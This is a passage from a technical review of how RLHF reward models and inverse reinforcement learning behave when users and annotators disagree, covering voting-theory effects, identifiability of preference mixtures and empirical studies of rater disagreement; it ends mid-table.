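This can change the winner among the spreadsheet replies. B gains from comparisons with C because every user prefers it to C, so the model ranks B first if C makes up more than 20% of the replies shown and A first if C makes up less. Two developers with the same users will therefore get different reward models if one's assistant often writes tutorials and the other's seldom does. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this sensitivity to the comparisons in the dataset as a key limitation of RLHF.

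Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the options also include A′, the copy of A with a stray space, which every user ranks just below A. If all pairs are shown equally often, A's Borda count rises from 0.6 to 0.73 because A always beats A′. B's count falls from 0.7 to 0.6 because the larger group prefers both A and A′ to B. A now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

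Uneven sampling is more damaging when the policy has to stay close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct such a case, which can be illustrated with β = 4.6 and three replies, X, Y and Z. Most users (95%) value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 5% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. X and Y each make up 1% of the replies in the comparisons and Z makes up the rest, so the scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. X wins about 5.1% of its comparisons with Z, while Y wins 5.9% because of the few users who value it highly, so Y gets the higher score. But if users compared X and Y directly, they would choose X 70% of the time.

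This does no harm if the policy can switch to Z. But if the starting policy almost never produces Z, the KL penalty may leave only X and Y as realistic choices. Training then favours Y over X, even though Y has a mean utility of 0.05 and X has 0.21. In the worst case, the distortion grows exponentially with β. The example requires the compared replies to be very different from the starting policy's own, as they might be if they came from another model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the compared replies come from the starting policy itself.

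If the developer chooses the two replies together instead of independently, the ranking need not follow any Borda count, and the loss can have no upper bound. The paper raises this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between the replies of two anonymous AI models. The leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. The paper proves that some sampling schemes have unlimited distortion, but not that the leaderboard's scheme is one of them.

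### Incentives to misreport

Users who understand how the reward model is fitted can sometimes get a better result by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this as a known property of the Borda count, citing the philosopher Michael Dummett. In the spreadsheet example, the larger group wants A but gets B. Its members can't increase A's wins, since they already choose A every time, but they can reduce B's wins by claiming to prefer C to B.

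If a share q of all users switch from reporting A over B over C to reporting A over C over B, B's Borda count falls to 0.7 − q/2 and C's rises to 0.2 + q/2. A overtakes B once q exceeds 0.2, which is a third of the larger group. If the whole larger group lies, C reaches 0.5, so A still wins as long as the smaller group answers honestly. But the smaller group can respond by claiming to prefer C to B. If more than half of its members do so, C's count rises above A's 0.6 and C, the tutorial, wins. The smaller group prefers this to A, the bare formula, but it is the larger group's worst result.

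Other voting rules share this weakness with the Borda count. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners can be manipulated this way in some situations, unless a single voter decides everything. The practical risk also depends on who provides the feedback. Hired labellers have little stake in what the assistant later says to strangers, and they seldom know how others answer. An organised group of users with a shared interest could have a larger stake and know more about other people's answers.

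### Models that cannot score every reply freely

A real reward model computes scores from features, so it can't score each reply as freely as the Borda theorem assumes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features and finds that the learned reward can contradict majority preferences even when every pair appears equally often.

In the same setting, the fit can also contradict a unanimous preference. In Rawat's example, every voter prefers c′ to c but the fitted reward ranks c higher, even though other weights would reproduce the majority's ranking of all the replies. This can happen because replies with nearly identical features get almost equal scores whatever the weights are, so the weights depend mostly on comparisons between other replies. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit with even sampling can't produce this reversal when users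 have consistent rankings, because a reply that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count.

More detailed features can solve only part of the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's excess loss, the amount by which its predictions fall short of the best possible ones, into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when the features fail to distinguish replies that people judge differently. The *agreement cost* arises when no single set of scores can fit the pooled percentages, however detailed the features are.

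Their example has three replies, y1, y2 and y3. Two thirds of answers favour y1 over y2, two thirds favour y2 over y3, and two thirds favour y3 over y1, forming a cycle. A coarse feature with the same value for y1 and y3 gives them equal scores, so the model predicts a 50% chance that y1 is preferred to y3, when the true figure is 33%. Finer features allow all three replies to have separate scores. But the three score differences around the cycle must sum to 0, while the log-odds in the data sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no scores can fit all three comparisons.

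Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two parts of the loss that move in opposite directions as features become more detailed, and they conclude that the most detailed features can be worse than an intermediate set. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, however, finer features can't raise the total loss. The paper assumes that they contain all the information in the coarser ones, so a model can ignore the extra detail and reproduce any reward it could have learned before. In the cycle example, the best fit predicts 50% for every pair with either set of features, so the total loss is the same and only its division between the two parts changes.

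In experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Limited data or imperfect training may explain this. The division into two parts is still useful because it shows that a larger model will not remove an error caused by disagreement between users.

### One labeller per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many principles of voting theory. They point out that usually at most one person labels each pair of replies, so the recorded preference rate for the pair is either 0% or 100%. They prove that a reward model trained on such data gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one.

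This is compatible with the Borda theorem. When every rate is 0 or 1, a reply's total wins equal the number of other replies it beats, which voting theorists call its Copeland score. A Condorcet winner beats all the others, so it has the highest total and Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead assume unlimited answers for each pair, which give the percentages for the whole population.

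The "majority" in Xiao and colleagues' result is therefore one person for each pair, and that person may disagree with most users. If the developer asks a different randomly chosen spreadsheet user about each pair, whoever compares B with C will choose B, but the other two answers will depend on who is asked.

| A against B | A against C | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 36% | A |
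| A | C | 24% | Three-way tie |
| B | A | 24% | B |
| B | C | 16% | B |

The fit matches the recorded majorities whenever they form a ranking. But it puts A first in only 36% of such datasets and B first in 40%, even though most users prefer A to either alternative. If a single random user judges all three pairs, the record is that user's ranking, and A comes first 60% of the time.

The result also treats each prompt's replies as separate alternatives with their own scores, whereas a reward model that generalises learns from many similar prompts. If thousands of users ask for formulas and the model distinguishes bare formulas, short explanations and tutorials by their features, each type of comparison will recur with different labellers. About 60% of the labels will favour the bare formula over the short explanation, although each pair of replies has only one label. The model then fits the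 pooled percentages, and if it can score each type freely, it again ranks the types by Borda count.

When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the model. The spreadsheet comparisons would then show that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, and the model would rank A first. But this treats a 60% majority the same as a unanimous one, so it discards the limited evidence in the percentages about how strongly users prefer one response. If the larger group values B at 0.9, using majority labels lowers mean utility from 0.94 to 0.6.

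## When do differences between users break the single-demonstrator assumption?

Developers pool demonstrations as well as comparisons. The taxi model fitted one set of reward weights to the routes of 25 drivers, as if one person had driven them all. When demonstrators want different things, a model like this can match their average behaviour exactly and still favour something none of them would do.

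### Two lengths and a reply that nobody writes

Suppose a developer asks users to write the reply they would want to a factual question. Half write 100 words with no sources, and the other half write 500 words with ten sources. Users could also write 300 words with five sources, but nobody does. The model's two features are the number of words and the number of sources, which average 300 and five.

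Let p be the probability of the short reply. The average length is 300 words only if the long reply has the same probability, which leaves 1 − 2p for the middle one. The average number of sources gives the same equation, so every p from 0 to 1/2 satisfies both constraints. The users' actual behaviour corresponds to p = 1/2, with an entropy of 0.69. Entropy reaches its maximum of 1.10 at p = 1/3, so maximum entropy gives each of the three replies a probability of 1/3.

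The model gives the three replies equal probabilities, so it must also give them equal rewards. An algorithm that starts with both weights at zero stops there, because the expected feature averages already match the observed ones. Weights of 0.01 per word and −0.4 per source would fit equally well, since length and sources rise together and the three rewards are still equal. Under the model, the users therefore appear indifferent, although each has a clear preference. A policy that follows the model writes the unwanted middle reply a third of the time.

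Jaynes would take the mismatch as a clue to a missing constraint, and squared length is a natural candidate. In units of 100 words, the users' average squared length is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The model must now also satisfy

p + 9(1 − 2p) + 25p = 13

The only solution is p = 1/2, so the model reproduces the two peaks. But the short and long replies still have equal rewards, so the model now describes a population in which everyone dislikes 300-word replies and is indifferent between 100 and 500 words. A user who always wants 100 words gets a 500-word reply half the time.

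The new reward also extrapolates badly because it rises with the squared distance from 300 words. Suppose that 2% of users write the middle reply and the rest split evenly between the short and long ones. (If nobody wrote the middle reply, the weight on squared distance would grow without limit.) The short and long replies then score 3.2 more than the middle one. A 700-word reply would score 12.8 more than the middle one, although no user has shown interest in a reply that long.

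### What each user gets from a matched average

A model that matches a demonstrator's average features earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. With several demonstrators, the matched averages belong to the group. If user i has weights w_i, and F_j lists the average features of user j's demonstrations, the model gives user i an expected reward of

w_i·F = (1/N) Σ_j w_i·F_j

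where F is the group average and N the number of users. Each user gets the reward of the group's average behaviour, valued by their own weights, and not the reward of their own behaviour.

Suppose half the users have a utility that falls linearly from 1 for a 100-word reply to 0 for a 500-word reply, and the other half have a utility that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the same range. Each user's own replies are worth 1 to that user, but the model gives everyone an average utility of 0.5, the same as always sending the middle, 300-word reply. If users find the middle reply worthless, their utility is no longer linear in the features and the guarantee fails. The model, which assigns the three replies equal probability, gives each user an average utility of only 1/3 in that case.

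If the users' utilities share a common scale, the average loss from pooling has a simple form:

average of w_i·F_i − (average of w_i)·F = Σ_k Cov(w_ik, F_ik)

For each feature k, the right-hand side takes the covariance between the weight users put on the feature and the amount of it in their demonstrations. Here the weights are −0.25 and 0.25 per 100 words and the lengths are 100 and 500 words, so the covariance is 0.5, which equals the loss. If all users have the same weights, every covariance is zero, even when some users demonstrate better than others.

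Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that if all demonstrators share one true reward and contribute equally many trajectories, the pooled policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward.

### Which differences are harmless

Users can differ in what they want, but also in how well they can demonstrate it, the situation they are in, the criterion they apply and how carefully they answer.

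| Difference | Example | When pooling is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | One user wants 100 words, another 500 | Users still rank the available replies in the same order |
| Skill | Everyone wants ten sources, but some people find only two | Average performance is good enough |
| Situation | A user wants short replies on a phone and long ones at a desk | The model's input includes the situation |
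| Criterion | One annotator judges accuracy, another politeness | The criteria favour the same replies |
| Noise level | One annotator reads carefully, another clicks quickly | Both kinds of annotator judge the same comparisons |

The single-demonstrator assumption requires annotators to be equally reliable, which is easy to overlook. Suppose all annotators share the same scores for replies, but half have a reliability β of 3 and half a β of 0.3. If one reply scores 1 point higher than another, the first group picks it 95% of the time and the second 57%, or 76% overall. Both groups favor the better reply, so the pooled ranking is correct when everyone judges the same comparisons, but the distances between scores are distorted. If the lead doubles to 2, the pooled rate rises only to 82%, and the log-odds rise from 1.17 to 1.53 instead of doubling.

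Suppose the two groups judge different comparisons. A leads C by 1 and B leads C by 0.5, and careless annotators compare A with C while careful ones compare B with C. A wins 57% of its comparisons and B wins 82%, so the fitted model ranks B above A. This could happen if a developer sends difficult prompts to experts and the rest to casual annotators.

Differences in situation can produce the same data as differences in taste. The two lengths might come from two groups of users, or from one group whose members all write short replies on their phones and long ones at their desks. Both cases give the same averages and therefore the same pooled model. In the second case, a developer can solve the problem by recording the device, but not by recording only the user's identity.

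When annotators rank replies by different criteria, the useful information is which criterion each annotator applied. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates replies on several criteria. The top and bottom replies have clearly different helpfulness scores when ranked by helpfulness, but almost the same helpfulness scores when ranked by truthfulness, so a single score cannot reproduce both rankings.

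Differences in taste can be harmless, even when users rank replies differently, if they meet Siththaranjan and colleagues' condition that deviations from the mean are independent and equally distributed across replies. *The Sign Estimator* finds that in other cases the standard method can give too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

A small experiment suggests that modeling groups of users separately may sometimes gain little, but its results are poor evidence that the users agreed. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, trained reward models on the judgments of 21 people who compared summaries. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and separate models for two groups of raters did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%,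 so all three models had learned very little about the raters' preferences.

### Separating skill from taste

Differences in skill are the easiest to model with a shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani assume demonstrator i acts on the weights θ + ε_i, where θ is the true reward weights and ε_i is that person's systematic misjudgment of them. Each person also has a precision β_i, which plays the same role as an annotator's reliability. The method requires a record of who gave each demonstration.

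The algorithm fits θ, ε_i and β_i together by maximum likelihood. It adjusts ε_i until the model matches demonstrator i's average features. It adjusts θ using the mismatches for all demonstrators, weighted by precision, so people who act consistently count for more. It lowers β_i if the model scores higher than demonstrator i's recorded behaviour on that person's perceived reward, and raises β_i if the model scores lower.

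Beliaev and Pedarsani found that their method outperformed ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning by an average of 30.3% in a simulated grid world. That test favours their method, because they generated the imperfect demonstrations from the same model of skill that the method fits.

A less circular test, on Atari games, combined demonstrations from a trained program with recordings of adept human players. Trained on both, the method scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the same learning algorithm without a model of expertise. But the human recordings came from browser screenshots, whose colours and sampling rates differed from the simulator's, and every method did badly when trained on them alone. The gain therefore probably reflects differences in recording conditions more than differences in skill.

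The data do not determine how much of a person's behaviour comes from the shared reward θ and how much from their own deviation ε_i, because adding any amount to θ and subtracting it from every ε_i changes no prediction. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that rewards other than the true one also maximise the likelihood, and that the fit could even set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by their deviations. Their practical version discourages this by penalising large deviations.

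Suppose the two groups of reply writers have equal precision, but one has a weight of −1 on length and the other a weight of 1. The penalty is smallest when the shared weight is 0 and the deviations are −1 and 1. The method would therefore estimate that length doesn't matter and treat all the users as mistaken about it. In an Atari game, the score is an independent reason to call some behaviour a mistake, but there is no comparable reason to think that a person who wants 100 words is wrong.

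*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) infers one person's reward weights and expertise together, without assuming that people share a reward. It defines expertise as how well people's choices serve their own objective. Expertise corresponds to the temperature of a maximum-entropy policy, with a higher temperature meaning more random choices. As with an annotator's reliability, though, behaviour alone does not determine the scale of the weights, so the scale must come from the learner's prior assumptions.

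### What anonymous comparisons hide

A developer who suspects that users' tastes differ would first want to know what mix of preferences they have. A mix is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. With anonymous comparisons, the mix may not be identifiable at all. If half the users rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, every comparison splits 50–50. The same happens if users are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, or if everyone is indifferent and answers at random.

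Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much one anonymous percentage leaves unknown. If a choice of the first reply is coded as +1 and of the second as −1, *persistent disagreement* is the variance between people in their average answer. It is 1 if half the users firmly want the first reply and half firmly want the second, and 0 if everyone flips a coin. A third possibility is that nobody prefers either reply and the form didn't allow a tie. All three produce a 50–50 split, so the developer cannot tell from the percentage whether to average out the noise, serve the users separately or ask a better question.

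Asking people the same question twice reveals persistent disagreement between them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that exactly half of this disagreement equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer. In the earlier example where 70 of 100 people choose A over B, this difference is 0 if the split is pure noise and 0.42 if everyone has a firm preference. Letting people decline to choose reveals ties.

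In the synthetic tests, only combining repeated questions with an option to abstain reliably separated the three explanations. The tests generated data under the assumptions of the proofs, including that a person's two answers are independent given their stable preferences. Noise will look like a firm preference if a person remembers their first answer and repeats it, and a stable preference will look like noise if they move from a phone to a desk between answers.

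Repeating each question still does not distinguish the two opposite camps from the six rankings, because users in both populations answer consistently. The developer has to link each person's answers to different questions. In the two camps, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but only a third do when the six rankings are equally common. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds more generally that even minimal information about annotators can substantially improve training, and that full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the single policy with the highest average reward.

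### Why a third reply helps

Asking each user to pick one of the three replies would also distinguish these populations. If users were split evenly between the two opposite camps, half would pick A, half would pick C and nobody would pick B. If they were spread evenly over the six rankings, a third would pick each reply.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies this contrast for rewards that are linear in known features f. Each user has their own weights w and picks replies with probabilities proportional to e^(w·f). The developer wants to recover the distribution of w from unlimited users who each give only one answer.

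To prove that comparisons can fail, they suppose that half the users have weights w and half have −w. If two replies' features differ by x, the first group picks the first reply with probability σ(w·x) and the second group picks it with probability σ(−w·x) = 1 − σ(w·x). The average is 1/2 for any w and x, so strong opposite preferences give the same average as weak ones or none.

A power series shows what is missing. With one feature, the share of users who pick the first reply is

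E[σ(wx)] = 1/2 + E[w]x/4 − E[w³]x³/48 + …

Only odd powers of w appear. Varying x can reveal the average weight but never E[w²], which is needed to measure how spread out the weights are. Now offer three replies whose feature values are −x, 0 and x. The share who pick the middle one is

E[1 / (1 + e^(wx) + e^(−wx))] = 1/3 − E[w²]x²/9 + …

This share does depend on the spread. At x = 1, indifferent users pick the middle reply 33% of the time, while two camps with weights of −3 and 3 pick it 5% of the time.

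For the positive result, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Jeremy Fox and co-authors proved for consumer choice in 2012. It says that one choice per user identifies the whole distribution of weights under four conditions:

- Each user chooses from at least three replies.
- The replies' features can take every value in some open region around zero.
- Users' weights are independent of the features of the replies they see.
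- If m_l is the average of the l-th power of the length of w, every m_l is finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over l = 1, 2, 3, … is infinite.

The last requirement, the Carleman condition, limits how common extreme weights can be. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy it. Users only have to name their favourite, not give a complete ranking.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet for an assistant. A developer cannot adjust thousands of learned features of a text independently, and the number of sources cannot vary continuously. Independence is plausible if the developer assigns prompts and replies at random. It fails if users write their own prompts and those who prefer long replies also ask different questions.

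Even when the conditions hold, accurate estimates may need a lot of data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that, under the conditions of the 2012 theorem, the identification of the distribution's cumulative probabilities is "necessarily irregular". Errors in estimating them therefore generally shrink more slowly than the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error. One such probability is the share of users who have a negative weight on length and so prefer shorter replies.

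Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, and an algorithm grouped the users by inferred type and trained a model for each group. For the opposite types, the models predicted preferences with 58.4% accuracy when users had chosen from three phrases, and with 51.5% and 55.0% when they had chosen from two. When each user's type was given, accuracy reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so the third phrase helped but most of the gap remained. For the other personality, accuracy was slightly higher with two phrases (65.1%) than with three (63.4%).

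In the two-length example, each user had in effect already chosen from three replies. Nobody wrote the middle one, which is evidence against indifference, but the first model lost that evidence by keeping only the averages. Even the full record would leave some ambiguity, because it could have come from two camps with opposite linear preferences or from one population that dislikes 300-word replies. A second demonstration from each user would help separate these explanations.

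### When the number of types is limited

Only some mixes of users are impossible to recover from comparisons. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study populations with exactly two types of user, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. They prove that comparisons determine both sets of scores and the size of each group, except in a set of cases with measure zero. One exception is two groups of equal size with opposite scores.

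There must also be enough replies. Four replies give six percentages but leave seven unknowns: three score differences for each of the two groups, plus the size of the first group. Five replies give ten percentages for nine unknowns. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. If the groups are almost equal in size and have almost opposite preferences, the percentages are so close to 50% that a developer with a realistic sample might not detect the groups.

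Rankings of three replies can also fail to distinguish between different populations of users. Suppose half the users rank four replies in the order ABCD and half in the order BADC. Li and colleagues point out that this population gives the same results for any three replies as one split between ABDC and BACD. For A, C and D, for example, both populations divide equally between ACD and ADC. The populations differ in whether the users who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no question about three replies can reveal that. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) had already given an example of this kind. Such examples don't contradict the 2012 theorem, because they use firm rankings of four fixed replies, while the theorem assumes noisy choices from replies whose features vary freely.

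The standard model for noisy rankings is Plackett–Luce, which picks the top reply by Luce's rule, then the second from those that remain, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that with k types and at most 2k − 1 replies, some different populations produce identical rankings. Two types are always identifiable from rankings of four or more replies. As a caution, they cite an earlier analysis that found four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates, since a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

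Such coincidences can be rare. The theorem shows that five or six types can't always be identified from complete rankings of eight replies, but Zhao and colleagues also prove that the exceptions have measure zero. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) similarly finds that ambiguity is rare with two types and three options if the developer knows the size of each group.

In tests on synthetic data, Li and colleagues' model sorted users into three or four types no better than chance when it was given comparisons of two replies, but it recovered the types from longer rankings. The failure with pairs may make it seem harder than it is to identify which types exist and how common they are, because even a developer who already knew both exactly could infer little about a person from one comparison.

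Long records from individual users would remove the need to guess their types. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a developer can determine a user's weights from ordinary comparisons if the differences in features span the feature space and the developer knows how often the user would make each choice. Each user must therefore judge more distinct comparisons as the number of features grows.

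## How much do real users and annotators disagree?

Separating users matters only if they want different things, and studies of real people differ widely on how often they do. Some find disagreement on nearly every item, while others find that direct conflict is rare. The figures depend on what the researchers ask, which replies they show, and whether they can tell differences in taste from inconsistent answers.

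### The large preference datasets

PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, dates from late 2023. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics of their choice. The participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

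In a survey beforehand, participants also rated the importance of various qualities in an assistant from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants largely agreed that an assistant should be accurate and helpful but differed widely on whether it should reflect their values.

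The conversations don't show how often people disagree about a particular reply, because each participant wrote their own prompts and rated different replies. If one person gives a reply 80 and another gives a different reply 40, the first reply may be better, or the two people may use the slider differently. The sample also overrepresents White, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English.

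In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected Community Alignment, a dataset that does include shared prompts. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies.

The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four replies. Most prompts contrasted either traditional with secular values or security with self-expression. Two replies took opposite sides, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default. The researchers scored the opposing replies 0 and 1 and the balanced one 0.5, then averaged each person's choices. In every country the averages clustered around the middle,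 but many people leaned clearly in each direction.

Part of this spread would appear even if everyone had the same values. A participant saw about 14 prompts on these two contrasts, or seven on each if they were equally common. If everyone picked at random among the three scored replies, a quarter of people would still average below 0.3 or above 0.7 over seven prompts.

Measured disagreement also depends on the replies annotators choose from. When Zhang and her co-authors sampled four replies at a time from each of 21 language models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. A grieving user who would prefer a religious reply can't express this if all four replies are secular, so low disagreement in a dataset may mean only that its replies were alike. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised the figures to 60%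 and 53%, and the researchers used this method for Community Alignment. Its annotators may therefore disagree more than they would about the replies an assistant normally gives.

### Several people judging the same reply

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. An average of 3.1 people rated each of 1,761 replies, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. The paper concludes that conflicting preferences are a fundamental feature of such evaluations.

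That figure counts every difference, even one between a 4 and a 5. Suppose three raters have the same opinion of a reply, and each has a 60% chance of giving it a 4 and a 40% chance of giving it a 5. All three ratings would match only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so the other 72% of cases would count as disagreement.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is more informative because it corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When rating toxicity, people in the same demographic group agreed more than chance would predict but were far from unanimous. Alpha was 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.38 among both women and men.

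Groups also differed from each other. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, although this figure comes from a regression on ordered categories and probably describes odds, not points on the scale. Even if we recorded raters' gender, ethnicity and politics, a lot of their disagreement would remain unexplained.

How developers handle these differences affects the trained model. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, averaging the ratings for each reply reduced it by 0.229, and taking the majority rating reduced it by 0.158. Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per reply, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them. Using only replies with unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by 0.039, but there were few such replies. Another language model judged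 the toxicity, and the researchers did not measure how well the models' replies suited the original raters.

Disagreement looks milder when annotators can declare a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict in 44% of cases and chose opposite winners in 10%. In the other 46%, one saw a tie and the other didn't. Without a tie option, some of these cases would have been opposite choices.

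*SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators choose one of four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.2% of items and all three differed on 8.3%, compared with 6.25% and 37.5% under random guessing. On average, two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Asking the same person twice

These figures combine real differences with noise. Saravanan and colleagues' method for separating the two requires several people to each judge the same pair of replies more than once.

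*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) estimates how consistent people's preferences are. Ten participants chose between two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated 75 of these judgments three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases. The other 32% may include ties, which the form allowed.

Suppose everyone has the same tastes and picks the better reply 80% of the time. Two answers to the same comparison then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whether they come from one person or two. Annotators who agree on 68% of comparisons may therefore have the same tastes.

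The estimate is rough, since 75 judgments from ten people leave a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. Participants repeated their choice in 73.9% of the 46 cases where they had first called a reply "much better" and in 58.6% of the 29 cases where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the strong preferences to build their reward model, but with so few judgments, the difference could be due to chance.

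Strong preferences also appear to be more reliable in a larger dataset. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analysed more than 57,000 votes from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. The strength of some annotators' preferences predicted whether another annotator would agree, with a correlation of 0.30. According to the paper, the strong preferences could reflect either a larger difference in reward or less noise.

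*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025. When shown the description of a good assistant that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may agree too readily with their own words, but nearly half chose to edit the text, mostly making small changes.

Their judgments of particular conversations were less stable. Participants talked with four models at once, then rated and ranked the conversations. The model with the highest rating also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants gave the ratings and rankings in the same session, so the mismatch can't reflect a lasting change of mind.

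Neither study of repeated judgments can compare people's tastes directly, because participants judged replies to their own prompts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both designs, but its annotators rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, not which was better. They later rated some pairs again in reverse order.

| Kind of similarity | Same person repeats the exact rating | Correlation between different people |
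|---|---|---|
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.69 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.45 |
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 0.47 |

People were about as consistent with themselves when rating meaning as when rating form, but they agreed with each other much less about meaning. This suggests that they had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, though 24 repeats are too few for us to be confident. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) also allows both comparisons, because it gave every participant the same 20 scenarios twice, but its participants chose actions for a robot.

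PRISM-X provides indirect evidence of how much differences in taste matter for training. A model trained on everyone's pooled feedback was the first choice in 28.5% of opening turns, and one that also learned from each person's own ratings was the first choice in 31.8%. The difference was borderline statistically significant. People may want similar things, or the personalized model may have had too little data, since the median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons.

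### When both replies are acceptable

A forced choice records a preference even if the person would be happy with either reply. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. One reply might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Two people could choose different replies even though both consider either one acceptable.

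Twenty Malaysian participants marked replies as acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked. For each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, three participants judged the same three replies. On 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority of the judges.

The published counts cover 321 judgments of three replies each, which gives 963 pairs. The participant accepted both replies in 395 pairs (41%), rejected both in 108 (11%) and accepted only one in 460 (48%). A forced choice would have produced a winner in every pair, hiding the 503 cases (52%) in which the participant accepted or rejected both replies.

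People who find the same two replies acceptable may still prefer different ones, so their disagreement can reflect a real difference in taste. But it does less harm, because each person gets an acceptable reply whichever one the assistant sends. To judge how serious a disagreement is, a developer should therefore also check how often one person's favourite reply is unacceptable to another. Sometimes a better reply removes the conflict, as one that explained both Malaysian dates would.

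The 79% is weaker evidence of shared approval than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies, or 65%. If they had accepted each reply at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support.

Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they thought about their choices. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a reply with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and the reason given was that it offered realistic options.

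Chua and colleagues also argue that picking one winner distorts which replies seem popular. Replies in position A won 57 prompts and those in position B won 36, although B had slightly more acceptances in total, 220 to 212. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the researchers' tie-breaking may account for much of A's lead.

### What simulated raters can show

In a simulation, researchers know what every rater wants, so they can measure which raters a pooled model serves badly. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise replies of 20–35 words, another detailed replies of 60–90 words, and the third technical replies of 40–60 words. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts.

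The researchers trained one reward model on the pooled comparisons. They also sorted the raters into three clusters by the replies they preferred, and trained a separate model for each. The table shows how often the models predicted each cluster's choices.

| Raters | One pooled model | Separate models |
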